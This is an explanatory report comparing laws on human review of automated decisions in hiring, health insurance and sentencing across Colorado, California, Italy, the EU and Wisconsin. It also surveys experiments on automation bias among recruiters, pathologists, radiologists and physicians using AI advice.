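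If the employer rebuts the presumption, the tool falls outside the law for that decision, and the applicant loses the explanation and the right to a review. This is reasonable if someone really considered her application, but she can't easily check whether anyone did, because the employer holds the evidence.

When the law does apply, the employer has 30 days after a rejection to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department later revised, treated a reference to "internal standards or policies" as too vague. It also required a deployer to reveal the person's score if the score was a principal reason for the decision.

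The applicant can then correct wrong facts about herself, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly defines such a review as one by a trained person who can override the decision, considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and doesn't default to it. According to Staney, AI may not assist in the review. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that an employer that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support the refusal with specific evidence. Relevant factors include harm to the person, cost, and whether qualified staff are available.

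The law leaves a gap for language models because it excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that influences the outcome. A summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job can hurt her chances as much as a low score, and a recruiter who reads only the summary will not know that it is missing.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). For the first budget year, the legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two fifths of one full-time employee's time.

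### Jobs in California and Italy

California has two sets of rules. The better known, SB 947 or the No Robo Bosses Act, covers only discipline and dismissal, so a rejected applicant needs the other set. Under SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relies primarily on software, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker so, according to the National Law Review (2026). The worker can ask for a description of the data.

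The human reviewer may corroborate the software's result with the same data the software used, or with other evidence such as personnel files. Checking against the same data is weak protection against errors in that data. If a warehouse scanner wrongly recorded a worker as idle for three hours, a manager who checks the output against the scanner log will confirm the mistake. Workers can't sue under the Act for lost wages. They depend mainly on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce it, or can bring an action for civil penalties on the state's behalf.

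For job applicants, the relevant rules are California's new privacy regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027. They cover only businesses above certain sizes and only software that replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Without such a person, the business must explain its use of the tool and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal for a tool that it uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Most vendors of hiring software would presumably say their products meet these conditions.

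Italy's Legislative Decree No. 179, in effect since 23 October 2026, has a much stronger sanction. It bars employers from basing final decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline or performance solely on automated processing, and any decision that breaks the rule is void, according to Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026). Employees can't waive the requirement. That conflicts with the argument that people should be free to prefer a machine, but an employee who depends on the employer for a salary may not be consenting freely. The decree protects employees better than applicants, because it excludes candidate selection even when that ends a person's application.

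### Federal pressure on state laws

Enforcement in Colorado is on hold because of a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 xAI challenged the original Colorado law, arguing among other things that designing an AI model is protected speech. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Executive Order 14365 had already directed the department to set up an AI litigation task force and had singled out Colorado's legislation as excessive, according to the National Law Review. Three weeks after the department stepped in, the governor signed the narrower replacement, which dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of xAI's complaint.

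Colorado may not enforce its new ADMT Act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion from xAI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file the motion, and the rules do not become final until 20 days after publication.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 1 December 2026, Barnes & Thornburg still described a patchwork of state laws with no uniform federal framework for AI in the workplace. Federal pressure has so far weakened and delayed Colorado's law but has not displaced state laws in general.

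### Refusals of medical care

Colorado's law covers decisions about health care, but it exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except in their role as employers. This exemption applies to most hospitals and health insurers. The law also exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration, such as software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Patients have to rely on rules specific to health insurance.

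California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to assess requests for care, but not to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of the provider who requested the treatment. The software may not rely solely on data about groups. The law lets insurers automate approvals because the harm to patients comes from wrongful refusals.

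Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide public health benefits to mostly older Americans, to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Medicare agency gave the example of an insurer using software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The insurer may not end payment because of the prediction alone, and must first reassess the patient's condition.

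A patient who is refused coverage can appeal to a different physician at the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. This gives patients a stronger position than job applicants have anywhere, because the independent reviewer doesn't work for the insurer, which would have to pay for the treatment.

Both sets of rules specify who must decide and what that person must consider, but not how long the review should take. A licensed doctor who signs fifty refusals in an hour meets the licence requirement, but a regulator would need the insurer's internal records to find out whether she considered each patient's circumstances.

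### Risk scores at sentencing

The leading US ruling on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and the judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. He appealed, arguing that he could not check COMPAS's accuracy because its method was secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool took his sex into account.

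The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, although he couldn't see how COMPAS weighted them. It also accepted that the score had not been decisive, since the trial judge had given other reasons and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court found it acceptable to take sex into account because doing so made the predictions more accurate.

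A judge in Wisconsin may therefore use COMPAS to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether the authorities can supervise someone safely in the community, and on what conditions. The score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that contains the scores has to warn the judge that:

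- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weights factors or calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
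- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Permitted and forbidden uses of a risk score are hard to separate. A judge who concludes from a score that an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community has more or less decided on prison. A judge who has seen the score can also easily find independent reasons for a sentence, because most offenders have a record that would support a harsher or a milder one. The warnings give judges reason to doubt the score but don't tell them how to correct it. A judge who learns that the tool may overestimate the risk posed by minority defendants still doesn't know whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 5.

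The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | What the reviewer must do or be able to do | What the affected person gets | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Significant decision by software alone, or a score on which others draw strongly | Consider all relevant data; change the decision | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest | Data protection authorities and courts | May 2018 |
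| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Understand, interpret, disregard or stop it | Notice of its use | National authorities | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 in regulated products |
| AI Act Article 86 | Harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | No separate requirement | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | National authorities | Formally August 2026; practical effect uncertain |
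| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output that materially influences a decision | Examine primary evidence; not default to the output; override it | Explanation, correction of facts, review if commercially reasonable | Attorney General | 1 January 2027; enforcement on hold |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse other information, change the decision | Notice, information, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | State privacy agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
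| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Corroborate the result | Notice and a description of the data | Mainly Labor Commissioner and prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |
| Italy, Decree 179 | Final employment decision, but not candidate selection | Decide effectively and independently | Explanation; an unlawful decision is void | Courts | 23 October 2026 |
| California SB 1120 | Insurer's use of software to assess care | Hold a relevant licence; consider the individual patient | A clinician's decision before any refusal | State health insurance regulators | January 2025 |
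| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusal on medical necessity | Have relevant expertise; consider the individual patient | Internal, then independent, appeal | Federal Medicare agency | January 2024 |
| *State v. Loomis* | COMPAS score in a Wisconsin sentencing report | Give independent reasons for the sentence | Written warnings to the judge; a chance to check the inputs | Appeal courts | July 2016 |

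The table has no row for US bail decisions. Colorado's law doesn't list criminal justice among its subjects, and the state's Department of Law says it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Under this statute, a Colorado resident applying for a job will have more rights against an automated score than one in jail awaiting a bail hearing.

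### One rejected applicant under four laws

Suppose Ana, the applicant for the payroll job, receives her rejection in March 2027. In one version, the software scores her below the threshold and nobody opens her application. In another, a recruiter sees her two-star rating, looks at her CV for twenty seconds and confirms the rejection.

In Germany, for example, Article 22 clearly covers the first version. The employer will probably argue that it needed software to handle the number of applicants, but even if that is right, Ana can ask for a human to review her application, explain that she spent two years caring for her father, and contest the result. The employer normally has a month to respond. If it ignores her, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. In the second version, she would have to show that a twenty-second review was only a token gesture, or persuade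 a court to extend the SCHUFA ruling to hiring software. She might well win, but few people would go to court over one payroll job.

Colorado law treats the two versions almost alike. Because the recruiter saw the score, the law presumes that it mattered, and twenty seconds with a CV is poor evidence of an independent review. The employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. If Ana then asks for a review, the employer must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. She may therefore wait 75 days for a result. Someone else will probably have the job by then, and the statute doesn't require the employer to keep it open. If the employer does nothing, she can't sue under this law, and the Attorney General can't act while the court order lasts.

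In California, SB 947 doesn't help Ana because she was never an employee. In the first version, she has a claim under the privacy rules if the employer is large enough, but the employer may avoid having to offer an opt-out or an appeal by showing that the tool only measures ability to do the job. In the second version, the employer will argue that the rules don't cover the tool because a recruiter was involved. Twenty seconds is hardly enough time to analyse the score and other relevant information, but Ana may never find out how long the recruiter spent.

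Neither version of Decree 179 protects an Italian applicant, because both concern candidate selection. Article 22 of the GDPR still protects her, since it applies throughout the EU. If the employer hired her and later used an algorithm to dismiss her without a real human decision, the dismissal would be void.

The recruiter's glance weakens Ana's position in Europe and California and makes little difference in Colorado. None of the four laws entitles her to the job. Because she has no payroll experience, the explanation is probably the most valuable result for her, since she can use it before her next application.

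### The cost of review

If an employer rejects 1,005 applicants for one post and a person spends five minutes reviewing each rejection, the reviews take about 84 hours, or roughly two working weeks. In the ICO's example of 10,000 applications for 100 roles, reviewing the 9,900 rejections at the same pace would take 825 hours, or about five months of one person's time. An employer that reviews every rejection this carefully loses most of the time it hoped to save with the software.

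Review on request takes much less time. If 5% of the 1,005 applicants ask, the roughly 50 reviews would take 25 hours, even at half an hour each. But it benefits only people who know their rights and are confident enough to use them, which was one of Huq's objections. An employer that wants to rebut Colorado's presumption can't review only the applicants who complain, because it needs evidence of an independent review when the original decision was made.

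The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its rules would cost. It also asked for at least twelve months to comply, and objected that the Attorney General's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" wouldn't be binding. The complaint about missing figures is fair, but there is also no figure for what wrongful rejections cost applicants, and without one nobody can tell whether 84 hours is too much.

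### Green's criticism of oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rest on an assumption the evidence doesn't support, that people can recognise and correct bad outputs. If they can't, the policy leaves the errors in place. It also helps an agency justify adopting a tool it couldn't otherwise defend, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that human rather than on the vendor or the officials who chose the tool.

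*Loomis* fits this description well. The court listed five serious reasons to doubt COMPAS but let judges keep using it, largely because they could exercise discretion. Those reasons would surely have been enough to bar COMPAS from determining sentences by itself.

Green would instead require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. This process suits courts and welfare agencies better than private employers, who don't answer to voters, although a regulator could demand the same evidence from a company.

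His criticism applies less to laws that still bind the deployer after it adds a human reviewer. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the state's law has "no categorical human-review exception", so an employer can't comply simply by adding a person. The criticism applies more to Article 22, which has pushed companies to add reviewers for years and gives them a legal advantage for doing so whether or not the reviewers catch any errors.

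### Conditions under which oversight can work

One could reply to Green that human review fails when organisations set it up badly, and that it is possible to specify what it needs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this by dividing oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, reviewers must have the relevant information, notice signs of a problem and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation, and a practical way to act without too great a burden.

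The manager in the ICO's case study concentrated on candidates marked green. She had the authority to put forward a strong candidate marked red, but she had no sign of which red candidates might be strong and no time to look for them. An employer could hide the colours until she has read the application, or ask her to read a random sample of the reds without knowing which applications are red. Training her to be more careful would probably achieve less.

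Of these conditions, the laws cover authority best. California's privacy rules also cover the ability to interpret the output, and Colorado's cover primary evidence and time. But Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and none of the rules in the table requires a deployer to measure whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. A company could measure this on a sample of cases in which it later learns the right answer, though in hiring it would have to employ some of the people it meant to reject.

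The framework also includes people who never look at individual cases. One person should monitor results over days or weeks and be able to retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance officer should be able to enforce legal duties. An analyst with 5,000 rejections could see that the tool marks down every applicant who took time off to care for a relative, even though a recruiter may see nothing wrong with any single rejection. This is fairly close to the institutional oversight that Green wants.

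Gaube and colleagues concede to him that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, that explanations of a model's output don't guarantee understanding, and that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly. They also warn that bad oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Their framework is a plan for organising review. They tried it on four case studies, including one in hiring, but didn't measure whether it reduced errors. In the hiring case, filling in their template revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other.

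## Laboratory experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Experiments can test whether reviewers correct software, because researchers control what it recommends and can compare good advice, bad advice and none. People choosing job candidates followed a biased tool up to 90% of the time, while people predicting whether defendants would reoffend changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted.

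### Choosing candidates with a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, including construction manager, nurse practitioner, housekeeper and usher. The participants were adults living in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 39, and they most often reported having a little experience of hiring or managing staff.

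In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and then picked three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, according to ratings the researchers had collected beforehand. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled race. Participants who ruled out the fifth candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

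Each participant completed the first scenario without AI and the next three with simulated AI recommendations. A neutral tool recommended one white and one non-white candidate. A severely biased tool recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. A moderately biased tool either copied or reversed the racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models.

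| What the tool recommended | White majority chosen, high-status jobs | White majority chosen, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People's choices did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between having no tool and having a neutral one. With a moderately biased tool, people favoured white candidates about as often as the tool did. When the bias was severe, they favoured them slightly less often than the tool did. The results cover 1,526 scenarios, after the researchers excluded 345 in which someone had picked the unsuitable candidate and 429 because of an error in the simulated recommendations.

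The design explains part of the effect. A participant with four equally good candidates and three places has no strong reason to prefer any, so a recommendation is an easy way to break the tie. The tool never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted a bad recommendation. It is also a weak test of automation bias because the résumés contained little evidence against the recommendations. The only warning was the race of the recommended candidates, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations.

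An employer with 10,000 applications still has many close cases, so a tool that leans towards white candidates in those cases will change who gets interviews, even though a person makes every choice. Wilson and colleagues describe this as a loss of autonomy for the reviewer, using Prunkl's account. A recruiter who learned that race had tipped her decisions would presumably not recognise them as her own.

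Doubting the tool protected people from its bias in only some cases. After the task, participants rated how good and how important the recommendations had been. Those who called them poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool recommended only non-white ones. When severe bias matched the stereotype of white candidates in high-status jobs and non-white candidates in low-status ones, people who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only 4% on average. They shifted by 49.3% when severe bias ran the other way. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people discount a bias they recognise but miss an unfamiliar one. The analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have followed the tool and then denied that it mattered to them.

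### Pathologists and radiologists

Medical experiments can test professionals on questions with right answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. One type of genetic test needs at least 25%, so an overestimate can lead a laboratory to test a sample with too few tumour cells and miss a mutation. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an estimate from a working AI model. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

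The experts' estimates were more accurate with the model's advice. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. At the 25% threshold, however, the advice caused slightly more errors than it corrected. In 29 of 560 assessments, an expert switched from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side after correct advice, and in 38, an expert switched from the correct side to the wrong side after incorrect advice.

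Those 38 cases out of 560 assessments give an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that an older review found in other medical fields. The figure is hard to interpret because in many of the assessments the model was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among cases where this error was possible must be higher. But some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure how many.

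The researchers also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On a version of this scale that runs from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.51. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

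Giving half the weight to a good, independent adviser's estimate is sensible, and people usually give other people's advice a weight of only about 30%. But the experts also moved towards the model's bad estimates, though less strongly. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points off on average, compared with 19.4). More experienced experts relied less on the model, and experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

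An earlier experiment with radiologists produced much larger errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The radiologists saw each suggestion while forming their own view, whereas the pathologists had already judged every image once.

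### Physicians with wrong advice from language models

Language models can generate equally fluent explanations for wrong and right diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

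Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Use of the tool was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

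The average covers all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with good advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so some of that loss may come from the lack of good advice in those cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have with no tool.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, 16 questions each. The physicians first answered unaided, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system built on a language model, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

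Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, and CORA helped them overall, although they gave up about a third of their correct answers when it was wrong.

### Why advice about defendants changed so little

Two experiments from 2019 tested people who predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. In the other, Green and Chen found that people with an algorithm's risk estimate predicted better than people without one, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but it affected the two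 groups differently when defendants were high-risk. The participants were laypeople, so neither experiment measured how judges behave.

The 7% and 90% figures aren't comparable. In the hiring experiment, 90% of final choices matched the tool's recommendations, but about half would have done so without it, so the tool raised that share by about 41 percentage points. The 7% is the share of all predictions that participants changed, and they had nothing to change when they already agreed with the algorithm. If they disagreed with it in 28% of cases, for example, changing 7% of all predictions would mean giving way in a quarter of the disagreements.

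Counting changes of mind also misses shifts too small to change a decision. A pathologist who first estimates 20% and then sees a model's estimate of 40% may settle on 30%, crossing the 25% threshold. If the model's estimate is 28%, giving it the same weight moves the pathologist only to 24%, and the decision stays the same. This explains how Rosbach and colleagues could find a 7% rate of harmful switches among experts who gave the software nearly half the weight in their estimates. The hiring task, by contrast, exaggerated the influence of the recommendations, because the candidates were so evenly matched that a slight preference was enough to change the result.

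The participants who predicted reoffending also had an opinion before they saw the advice, and the defendant's age and record gave them grounds for it. In the hiring task, the recommendations appeared beside the résumés, so people might never have formed a separate view. Because of these differences, the results don't show that people defer to machines about jobs and resist them about crime. To compare the two fields, researchers would need to run the same design in both, with the same order of steps and equally clear evidence. The low figure is consistent with how often real judges override risk scores, but judges have other reasons to depart from a score.

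### What a reviewer adds when the software is better

Green and Chen's participants made good advice worse by mixing it with their own judgement, a problem that matters more as software improves. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents imitate a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system starts with a patient's first complaint and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order.

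IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's system got 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36.1% right. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The comparison left out the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hardest cases, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, so most of the system's advantage came from the underlying general model.

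Suppose one of these generalists reviewed the software's diagnoses. The software would be right in about 253 of the 304 hard cases and wrong in 51. If the physician's own accuracy were 36% in both groups, she would have the correct answer in about 18 of the cases the software got wrong, but a wrong answer in about 162 of those it got right. Even if she overrode the software in all 18 of the first group, she would improve on it only if she overrode it in no more than 17 of the second. These cases look alike to her because she disagrees with the software in all of them. Her real chance of helping is probably smaller, since the cases the software gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

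Physicians working with AI show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found no significant benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, although the model did much better by itself. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), built and tested a version of GPT-4 that compares its diagnoses with the clinician's and comments on the differences. The 70 US clinicians in the trial scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with this system, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians using it, so there was no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI's performance.

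A physician might still contribute information. In a simulation, the software can request any fact in the case file, but a real patient may be too embarrassed to mention a symptom, or the file may belong to someone else. A reviewer who checks the facts that go into the software could catch errors that more machine reasoning would not. This is closer to what the official did for Catherine Taylor, whose background check had gone wrong, than to working out the diagnosis again and comparing answers. MAI-DxO hasn't yet been tested under these conditions. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

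### Deciding before seeing the output

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. Everett and colleagues tested this by assigning some clinicians to see the AI's analysis first and others to answer first. Overall scores were 85% for those who saw the AI's analysis first and 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

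This is weak evidence against deciding first. The AI was usually right, so moving towards its answer usually helped, and the researchers planted no errors for an independent judgement to guard against. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Deciding first therefore doesn't remove the influence of bad advice, though it may reduce it. An experiment that randomly varied both whether people decided before seeing the advice and whether the advice was correct would measure any reduction.

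Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians' diagnoses can influence the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Agreement produced this way is worth little as a second opinion, but a clinician could easily mistake it for confirmation. Software designers can prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's diagnoses.

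Recording the reviewer's first answer also provides the figures for working out whether review reduces errors. Chanda and colleagues could report 110 corrections and 23 spoiled answers only because they had the unaided answers.

### Explanations and citations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot bad reasoning and reject systematically biased predictions. The clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, which wasn't a significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. A review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

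*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar failure with the longer reasoning that language models produce. When a model's answer was biased, physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. They tended to rate these answers neutrally or poorly, so they seem to have suspected a problem but been unable to use that suspicion to improve their own answers. People in the hiring experiment who had a low opinion of the recommendations also followed them.

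Citations look more promising because readers can check them against something outside the model. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physicians had initially been wrong, they abandoned their mistake 77% of the time if they thought the source supported CORA, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when CORA was wrong and the physicians had initially been right, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought the source supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't.

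Trusting the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Careful readers were least able to catch the errors in answers that seemed supported. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more inclined to see support in its sources.

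### Training, warnings and withheld answers

Employers often use bias training, and some of it includes the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas such as high status. Wilson and colleagues gave half their participants a race and status version of the test before they chose candidates, and gave the other half the same version afterwards. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by about 13%.

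That figure is a trend. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The figure also measures whether participants leaned towards the stereotype, so it doesn't show that the test made them better at resisting the tool. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. If the effect is real, it may have come only from reminding participants of stereotypes a few minutes before the task, and an employer would want to know whether it lasts until the following week.

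Training about AI has also had mixed results. The physicians in Pakistan did badly when given flawed advice, despite 20 hours of instruction. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without the course, but flawed advice was clearly still a large problem after it.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two warnings. The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to give the physicians realistic expectations. The second was a red, amber or green rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three other language models. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence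 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best result among the remedies, partly because the warning shows a physician which cases deserve attention. The researchers tested both additions together, so either could be responsible. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural errors, which several models may share. The physician now relies on more models to know when to distrust the first one, which may well make her more accurate but leaves her less independent than the phrase "human review" suggests.

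Software can also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a test in which 125 clinicians making treatment decisions saw all of an inaccurate AI's outputs and 134 saw only those the system didn't withhold. Clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time. Seeing all of the AI's outputs lowered their accuracy, and withholding the doubtful ones raised it only to 55%. Withholding also increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing output to mean that nothing was wrong. In a hospital, that could leave a sick patient untreated, so designers would need to make a withheld output look very different from a finding that nothing is wrong.

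### How the laboratory differs from the job

Mistakes in these experiments hurt nobody, since the patients are invented and a participant who shortlists the wrong applicant for an usher job loses nothing. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, or more deferential if, for example, a doctor fears having to explain why she overruled software that turned out to be right. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

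The recommendations were also wrong far more often than a good tool's would be. Half of the recommendations in the flawed sets given to physicians were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions that followed the first ten. Frequent mistakes give people a chance to become suspicious. Someone who has watched a tool be right 500 times in a row may stop looking. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't create that habit, and Wilson's participants made only four decisions each.

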